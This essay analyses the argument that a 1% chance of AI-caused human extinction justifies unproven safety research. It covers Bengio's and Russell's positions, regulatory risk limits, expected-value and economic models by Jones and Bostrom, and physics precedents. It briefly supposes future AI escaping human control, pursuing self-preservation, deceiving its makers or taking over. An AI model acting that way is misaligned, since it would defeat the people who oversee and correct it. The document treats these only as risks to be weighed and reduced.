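# Whether a 1% risk of human extinction from AI justifies unproven safety research

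## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future systems, more capable than people at most intellectual work, could escape human control and kill everyone. Nobody has shown that this will happen or proven a method of preventing it. One response is that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it makes research that might lower the risk worth doing, whether or not the research is guaranteed to succeed.

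Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award in 2018, has made this case several times. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction was "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in April 2026, he said that even if a research agenda had no guarantee of working, given the stakes it would be "irrational not to give it a shot". He had in mind his own agenda, a design for an honest AI that he calls Scientist AI. He also argued that when it is so uncertain what will work, it is foolish to put all the money into one approach, by which he meant the AI companies' habit of patching their existing systems. In the full transcript, published by 80,000 Hours, he acknowledges that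 nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that the patches will fail.

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The probability that AI causes human extinction is at least 1%.
2. A loss of that size, at that probability, is intolerable.
3. Some research has a real chance of lowering the probability.
4. Therefore people should pursue that research without waiting for a guarantee that it will work.

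Bengio is more cautious about the first premise than the list suggests. Wiblin reminded him that in 2023 he had put his p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 20%. Bengio replied that he would now rather not give a number, because there are no scientific data to calculate one from. The 1% is best read as a minimum that he thinks few people can confidently rule out.

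One way to reach such a number is to break the catastrophe into steps. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invited readers to put probabilities on four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a goal whose achievement would be catastrophic.
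- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)), where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who gives A a 50% chance, B and C 10% each, and the defences a 90% chance of working gets 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.1, or just under 1%. A person can therefore reach roughly 1% without holding extreme views. But the formula treats B and C as independent, and it gives the probability of catastrophe in Bengio's broad sense, which includes severe damage to democracy and human rights. The probability of extinction would be smaller.

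### Three decisions

The four lines mix three decisions: whether to build advanced AI, how much to spend on lowering its risk, and which research to fund. The lines read like a single chain of reasoning, but each decision depends on a premise that the other two don't need.

Deciding whether to build AI requires weighing the risk against the benefits, which the premises above leave out. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that medical breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if they came with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. A reader can accept that the risk is 1% and still reject his judgement about that trade-off.

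If the second premise is true as it stands, it most directly implies that nobody should build the system, not that anyone should do safety research. Bengio comes close to agreeing in the same essay, where he writes that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, solving the control problem would not be an absolute necessity, because everyone could simply refrain from the dangerous experiments. In his account, research becomes urgent because they are racing instead. The argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that somebody will probably build the system anyway.

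A risk does not have to be "intolerable" to justify spending on research to reduce it. A society that accepts a 1% risk in exchange for AI's benefits would still do better to halve it to 0.5%, if the research needed costs less than the reduction is worth. Drivers accept the risks of the road and still pay for airbags. A 1% risk can also be too high to run even if no research would reduce it. In that case the third premise is false and the conclusion about research no longer follows, but the case against building AI gets stronger.

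In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the first two decisions separately. They calculate how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. In their baseline, the planner may prefer to give up the technology if the risk cannot fall to zero. The planner may accept the risk if wellbeing keeps rising without limit as consumption grows, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it. The results depend on a welfare function that economists have rarely applied to extinction, and Growiec and Prettner advise caution, but the distinction between tolerating a risk and paying to reduce it does not depend on their particular numbers.

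The third premise is too weak to guide the choice of research, because many projects have some chance of lowering the risk, and money or staff given to one are not available to another. A funder needs a comparative premise, that this project lowers the probability of catastrophe more than the best alternative use of the same resources. Bengio's appeal to variety supplies part of it. If the companies' patches turn out to be enough, a second approach adds little safety, so its value lies mostly in the cases where the patches fail. A funder should therefore ask how likely the new approach is to work in those cases. Multiplying that chance by the risk of catastrophe gives the probability of making a difference, which is the chance that a particular effort prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. With a 1% risk, a programme that would avert one catastrophe in ten has a 0.1% probability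 of making a difference.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies from a given cause within a stated period. Existential catastrophe is a wider category. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter 2020 definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include outcomes in which humans survive. The forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* gives the example of permanent rule by a misaligned AI, under which humanity's potential could go unrealised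 even if the species lived on indefinitely. The definitions could differ in a case where machines killed every human and built a civilisation of their own. Ord's would plainly apply, but under Bostrom's one could dispute whether Earth-originating intelligent life had ended.

People use p(doom) even more loosely. Growiec and Prettner say it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, but others use it for any existential catastrophe, over various periods or with no period specified. Two people who both say 5% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

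The meaning of Bengio's 1% shifts in the same way. With Wiblin he spoke once of a 1% chance "that we all die" and once of a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad", and the statement to the Wall Street Journal covered the destruction of democracies as well as extinction. Extinction is only one of the outcomes in the broader class, so someone who will not accept a 1% chance of the whole class has to set a lower limit for extinction. The broad reading also changes the third premise, because some of the work that lowers the broader risk is diplomatic. Research that stops an AI from deceiving its makers does nothing against people who use an obedient AI to seize power. Bengio readily admits this, and he now thinks an AI-backed dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control.

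### Expected deaths

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive over the next ten years. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Counting only deaths from this cause, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion + 0.99 × 0, or 80 million. This figure is useful for comparing the gamble with other things, but it isn't a forecast, because in this example either everyone dies or no one does. Research that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would avert 8 million expected deaths and leave 72 million.

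The period matters as much as the percentage. A 1% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.1% a year. A 1% risk every year compounds to 9.6% over a decade, nearly ten times as much, and to 63% over a century. The risk could also be concentrated in a single event, such as the first release of a system able to take over, after which the survivors would be safe from that cause. Growiec and Prettner model both kinds. In their continuing case, a hazard rate m(t) acts at every moment, and the probability that humanity is still alive at time t is M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s)ds). If the hazard never falls, that probability approaches zero, so extinction is eventually certain however small the yearly risk. Bengio gave no period for his 1%, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he predicted major risks could start to appear in five to ten years.

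Expected value gives every percentage point of risk the same weight, but calling a risk "unacceptable" does not. Wiblin gave Bengio an example in which crude fixes could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, and a much more rigorous approach could cut it from 10% to zero. By expected value, the rigorous approach is a quarter as valuable, because it removes 10 points rather than 40. Bengio answered that it is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, which is true because the crude fixes divide the risk by five and no finite division reaches zero. Wiblin is right about expected deaths. Bengio's reply makes more sense for someone who has a risk threshold, a probability of harm above which an activity is not permitted, because a 10% risk would still be above it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio applies a threshold when he wants the probability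 of extinction to be "infinitesimal". He also writes there that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win", which fits expected value and is enough to support the case for unproven research.

Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will spend to prevent one expected death. In US policy it is about $10 million. The measure doesn't require anyone to put a price on their own life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

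People disagree about whether such a price, based on small, scattered risks, also applies to human extinction. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, once valued the loss from a planet-destroying accident at a particle accelerator at $600 trillion, using $50,000 a person because the probability was so tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could halt such a machine, objects that the value of a life does not change with the probability of losing it. The objection seems right for an expected-value calculation, which already multiplies the loss by its probability. Lowering the value of a life because the probability is small counts that probability twice. The article instead multiplies $129,000, an estimate of the value of one more year of life, by a population of 6 billion and by the number of years the Earth has left. The total is $774 trillion for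 a single year, and counting people who will be born after everyone now alive has died can make it almost arbitrarily large.

Some hold that expected deaths understate how bad extinction would be, mainly because they leave out the people who would otherwise have been born later. By that measure, a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. But if 80 million died, the remaining 99% of humanity could still have children, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation. The 80 million figure leaves out most of the loss on an impersonal view, which counts the welfare of possible future people. It leaves out much less on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, because on that view people who never exist can't be harmed.

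Growiec and Prettner give another reason, which is that people can hedge against their own deaths by having children but have no comparable hedge against everyone dying at once. Humanity may therefore be less willing to risk extinction than its members are to risk their own lives. They trace this to evolution, which favours more caution about shared risks than about equivalent individual ones. That explains why people might have such a preference, but it doesn't show that they should.

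The value of the lost future depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later welfare counts for less. Growiec and Prettner note that with no discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value and any future that ends has finite value, so no benefit could make up for extinction. Their calculations use rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. Welfare a century from now keeps about 82% of its weight at the lower rate and less than 1% at the higher rate.

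## Levels of risk that have been called acceptable

Bengio says that a 1% chance of extinction is too high, but he has not said what chance would be low enough, except to call it "infinitesimal". Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, by contrast, have to tell operators what probability of killing people they will allow. Most proposed limits for extinction risk draw on the limits these regulators set.

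### How regulators set a limit

Britain's system came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable for workers and the public. He wanted them to be based on public opinion. HSE later said that this use of "tolerable" was new. HSE's 1992 document on nuclear stations defined three regions of risk, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

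A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. An operator may run a risk between the two only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the UK nuclear industry's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant-year, and the lower limit is 1 in a million. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a higher upper limit for workers, at 1 in 1,000 a year. Actual risks are usually far below these upper limits. For example, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work at less than 1 in 100,000.

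ALARP obliges an operator to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, so the operator can't refuse a measure merely because it costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. HSE likes the rule because it lets HSE set goals without prescribing how to meet them. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the rule vague and think it encourages harmful risk aversion. Some practitioners, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, also object to the way companies turn HSE's criteria into targets (*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*). HSE expects companies to consider only hazards that are a "reasonably foreseeable" cause of harm. People who doubt that AI could take over would say that a takeover fails this test, and a numerical limit wouldn't settle that disagreement.

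Nuclear regulators also set targets for the accident itself, whether or not anyone dies. In the United States the usual benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The nuclear benchmarks are yearly, and the equivalent limit for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year is 3 in a million.

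Regulators have set acceptable levels of risk in three ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied other regulators, which may be why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million per person per year. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that limit than it seems.

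### Stricter limits for larger death tolls

The limits for individuals are the same for a plant that might kill one neighbour and a plant that might kill a thousand at once. Many regulators therefore add a "societal" limit, which falls as the number of deaths in a single accident rises. The Dutch limit for the nuclear industry is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. That is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold rise in the death toll cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, so expected deaths at the limit fall by a factor of ten.

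One argument for the steeper curve is that concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites an example from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. In the value system he described, one person disabled for a year is worse for society than 365 people disabled for a day each. Another argument is public reaction to a major disaster, which *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* lists among the things society may want regulators to control. Extinction would leave no public to react, but it would also leave no survivors to rebuild, which is a reason for strictness that doesn't apply to chemical accidents.

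Regulators differ enormously in how strict they are. Under the UK Health and Safety Commission's limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and 1 in a million is acceptable. For an accident of the same size at fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office sets these limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Both Swiss limits are 100,000 times as strict, and the difference in the hazards covered can hardly explain all of that gap.

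### Experiments that might have ended the world

Physicists have occasionally had to ask whether an experiment could kill everyone. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb might start an unstoppable fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. In a written analysis, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues gave strong physical reasons why it would not, but they conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

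The figure usually attached to this episode, three in a million, comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a probability in the Los Alamos analysis. Hans Bethe, who had been at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never disowned the interview, and Kent infers that he did regard three in a million as roughly the most he would accept, in the middle of a world war. With about 2.3 billion people alive in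 1945, that risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. Bengio's 1% is more than 3,000 times Compton's probability.

One public fear in 1999 was that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also argued from observation that the danger per collision can't be large, because cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

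Two groups used this argument to set upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. Arnon Dar and colleagues' main bound was 2 in 100 million. Wit Busza and colleagues' bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were. Both groups at first called such bounds reassuring. Kent multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths under Dar's main bound and up to 60,000 under Busza's most cautious one. He then asked whether the government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and thought it clearly would not have. To reject the risk of extinction as well, he needs only to assume that a society should not prefer a small chance of losing everybody to the certain loss of the same expected number of people.

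Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called multiplying the risk by the number of victims "absurd". His objection seems weak, because without that step a risk to one person counts the same as an equal risk to everybody. The reviewers had also made plainer mistakes. Dar's group wrote that their bound showed the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, one catastrophe would be expected in that time. Busza's group withdrew their reassurances after Kent criticised them. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorisation based on the revised assessment.

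His criticism doesn't imply that the collider was dangerous. A bound is only a limit on how high the risk could be, and he accepted that the risk was exactly zero if current physics is right. The position with AI is worse in one respect, because there is no natural record of billions of years of encounters with machines cleverer than people from which to derive even a loose upper bound.

Kent calculated what limit on extinction risk would be consistent with established policy. British guidance on nuclear waste treated a risk above 1 in a million a year as too high even for an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this to the deaths of everyone in the world gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. He then included future generations. If ten billion people at a time live 100 years each for the billion years the Earth may remain habitable, the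 total is 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which permits an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural one. The chance that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year, and the chance that one hits and wipes out humanity may be up to ten times lower. Kent rejects the test. He points out that everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that those deaths were few compared with deaths from other causes. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

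### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit for AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he told the journalist Damian Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

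If the 1% risk in Bengio's argument is spread evenly over ten years, it is about 0.1% a year. That is 100,000 to a million times the risk Russell would allow, which is between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. Among 8 billion people, Russell's limit means between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year, while a 0.1% risk means 8 million.

He gave a different multiple in February 2026, when he said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Dividing a 10% to 50% chance of extinction by one in 100 million gives that range. If he calculated it this way, he was comparing a total probability with a yearly limit, and spreading the total over ten years would make the multiple ten times smaller.

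Russell's starting point varies too. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as 1 in a million a year, while Russell gave Whitworth a figure of 1 in 10 million. The American benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000, is 1,000 times looser than that figure. Tightening the American benchmark by the same factor of 10 to 100 would put the acceptable yearly risk of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A risk of 0.1% a year would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high.

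The factor of 10 to 100 is the weakest step. If Russell had scaled by deaths, it would mean that a meltdown kills between 80 million and 800 million people. Scaling by any realistic death toll would give a far lower limit, and how much lower depends on the rule:

| Basis of the limit | Permitted extinction risk per year | How many times higher 0.1% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, looser end | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
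| Russell, stricter end | 10⁻⁹ | 1 million |
| UK upper limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled by deaths | about 10⁻¹¹ | 80 million |
| UK nuclear waste policy, scaled by deaths | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 trillion |
| Swiss upper limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled by deaths | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 trillion |
| UK nuclear waste policy, counting future generations | about 10⁻²² | 10¹⁹ |
| Dutch rule extended to 8 billion deaths | about 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

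These limits differ by a factor of several hundred trillion, so they can't all be what consistency with existing policy requires. Regulators drew their curves for accidents that kill tens or thousands of people, and their methods don't show that the same slope should continue to 8 billion deaths. Proportional scaling also leaves out future generations, so anyone who counts them will find it too lenient. Still, a risk of 0.1% a year is at least 100,000 times higher than every limit in the table, so a person can be sure it exceeds the correct limit even if they are very unsure which limit that is.

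Russell has a second justification that doesn't depend on scaling. In testimony on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said that people need confidence that the risk is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This is effectively the asteroid test, which would explain why his range coincides with the estimates of natural extinction risk. Kent's objection that one danger doesn't excuse adding another applies here too.

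Under a limit like Russell's, safety research can be valuable even if it leaves an AI system too dangerous to build. Research that halved a risk of 0.1% a year would reduce expected deaths by 4 million a year, but the system would still be at least 50,000 times over the limit. Researchers would have to cut the original risk by a factor of 100,000 or more to make the system permissible. Crude fixes that each remove some fraction of the danger are unlikely to achieve that.

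### Thresholds in the AI companies' frameworks

AI companies have mostly avoided putting a number on acceptable risk. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, but the agreement let each company choose whether to define its thresholds by estimated risk, by its models' capabilities or in some other way. When Koessler and colleagues looked at the companies' policies that year, those that had set thresholds had defined them by capability, which doesn't require a company to state the probability that anyone will die. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, matched particular capabilities to particular safety measures. A company using such a policy tests whether a model can, say, give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and if it can, adds safeguards before going further.

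Testing for a capability is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But Koessler and colleagues observe that the companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely the harm was. A threshold set that way may be too strict, because attackers might never get access to the model, or it may allow more risk than anyone would knowingly accept. A policy's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might also permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

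They recommend deriving capability thresholds from limits on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could contribute to a disaster, and then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Setting the limit beforehand prevents a company with a finished, profitable model from looking at its risk estimate and then deciding that it is acceptable.

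The same incentive can distort the estimate instead. A company that must show a risk below 1 in 100 million has every reason to produce an estimate that low, and with little data from past incidents an outsider would struggle to refute it. For extinction, there can be no past incidents. Setting limits also requires deciding how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues, who would prefer regulators to make these choices, reply that companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model. While estimates remain unreliable, the researchers want limits to "inform" decisions, not determine them. A company that crossed a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers.

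Russell agreed in his testimony that the risk of extinction is very hard to quantify, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that this is a reason not to make them more capable. In September 2026 he told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that developers should not be allowed to proceed until they demonstrate the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this burden of proof as normal in high-risk industries with mature risk management. The disagreement is about who must provide proof when the risk is unknown. Developers who must prove safety and can't do so have to stop, but they may proceed if a regulator must first prove that the limit has been passed and can't.

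Competition makes a limit harder to define. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would normally count only the risk that a new model adds, which depends on what rivals are assumed to release. If a company may assume that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, its own model adds almost nothing, and each company can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. A limit on the total risk from all developers would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the permitted risk among them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues more broadly that governments never set safety goals for AI of the kind they set for nuclear power, and that promoters of AI have used talk of an arms race to lower safety standards. Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according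 to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

### Limits that leave out the benefits

Regulators consider an activity's benefits when they choose a risk limit, but usually ignore them when they apply it. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals, it compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. According to Koch, people accept the risk of a meltdown partly because the benefit is clear. Applying a nuclear limit to AI therefore also applies a judgement about the value of electricity, and AI might be worth much more than electricity, or less.

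Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone, and its medical discoveries saved 100,000 lives a year. The risk amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. Russell would forbid the system, because its risk is 10 to 100 times his limit. If only deaths among people now alive matter, the ban would result in a net loss of more than 99,000 lives a year. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives also count, the same risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives a year, and the ban looks clearly right. So whether Russell's limit forbids too much depends largely on how much weight future people get, a question no nuclear regulator had to settle to license a reactor.

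Kent calls it partly fair to object that he too leaves out benefits. The objection doesn't affect his main argument, because people who say that the collider must not kill 120 people have already taken its scientific value into account. It applies more strongly to his limit of 10⁻¹⁵, since a discovery in basic physics might have a small chance, quite possibly larger than 10⁻¹⁵, of saving a vast number of lives later. He also points out that benefits can make a risk worth running but never negligible, which was the word used to reassure the public about the collider.

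*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI at once. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A limit on risk alone leaves out AI's benefits, but this matters less at 5%, because 5% of 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and few proposed benefits are that large. It matters most when the risk is near the limit, where a modest benefit could outweigh it. A fixed limit on added risk could even forbid a system that made extinction less likely overall, such as one that added a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million but removed a larger risk from engineered pandemics.

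## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify, and who may accept it

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. A 1% chance of extinction has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and at the current rate that many people die in less than 16 months. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, not building it would also lead to deaths. This is the strongest challenge to the claim that a 1% risk is unacceptable. Its force depends mainly on how much longer or better the AI would make people's lives, and on whether they could get the same benefits later at less risk.

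### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In one of his models, AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but carries a one-time risk, δ, of killing everyone as soon as people adopt it. A planner who maximises expected welfare should adopt it if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where U is the discounted welfare of everyone alive now or later. The highest acceptable risk is therefore δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

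The size of this limit depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Jones uses a standard utility function with a curvature parameter, γ. The higher γ is, the less each extra dollar adds and the more the planner dislikes gambles. He gives death a value of zero and fits the function to the US value of a statistical life, $10 million. Over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times what the average person consumes. So if today's consumption is 1 unit, a year of life today is worth 6 units.

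With γ = 1, known as log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, without limit, and at 55 times today's consumption a year is worth 10. With γ = 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption raises that from 6 to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no increase can raise it above 7. A planner using this function would therefore see at most one unit of possible gain to weigh against the six that extinction would take away.

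Ordinary growth would deliver much of that gain anyway. With γ = 2, the discounted average value of a year of life is 6.5 if consumption grows at 2% and 6.83 if it grows at 10%, so the limit is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9%. With log utility the averages are 7 and 11, and the limit is about 36%. Jones gives these limits for the one-time risk, using γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
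|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A risk-averse planner would accept far more extinction risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In his model, this lowers the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare from 2% to 1.5%. The same yearly wellbeing then adds up to a third more, so the planner would break even at a 25% chance of extinction, even if nobody became richer. Jones says reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk and don't lose their value as people get richer.

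In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones put the acceptable extinction risk at 33% with log utility, 2% or less with γ of 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 2% figure fits γ = 3, but the paper's one-time limit for γ = 2 is 4.9%. The 33% comes from another model in the paper, in which each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is now the yearly risk, so the ratio is 10. With log utility, it takes 40 years to reach that point, and the cumulative chance of extinction by then is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

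If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner should never start using AI, even with log utility. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up". Doubling one of them changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none, so the 33% is not a reliable guide to how much risk society should take.

The table assumes that AI makes growth five times as fast for ever. Every limit in it is above 1%, which seems to count against Bengio, but if AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, Jones's formula would give a limit of 1.5% with γ = 2 and about 0.65% with γ = 3. Whether prosperity alone could justify a 1% risk therefore depends on how much growth AI would bring and which γ is right, and neither is known. Jones gives a reason to doubt log utility, which is that it implies any risk short of certain annihilation is worth taking for infinite consumption.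 He finds this unappealing.

### Longer lives against a chance of extinction

Jones's risk-averse planner accepts large risks only in exchange for longer lives, and Nick Bostrom bases his case directly on that benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI far more capable than people and counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette can expect to go on living, whereas everyone now alive is going to die anyway.

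His first calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that held everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

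If the treatments add only 20 years, so that people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also falls for anyone who cares less about the distant future. By Bostrom's formulas, a person who discounts future years at 3% a year should accept at most a 44% risk, even for the 1,400 years.

By this measure, an AI would offset a 1% risk of extinction if it let people live about five months longer, which is 1% of the 40 years the average person has left to live. Someone who dismisses 1,400-year lives as fantasy could still think that AI might add five months. However, only months that people could not have gained some other way should count. If medical research without superintelligence would have produced the same treatments just as soon, those treatments don't offset any of the risk.

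Bostrom's calculation shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under his assumptions. He does not claim that such a risk is acceptable, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He adds in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 96% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% can live for 1,400 years. That would also raise average life expectancy, but hardly anyone would think that this made the killing permissible.

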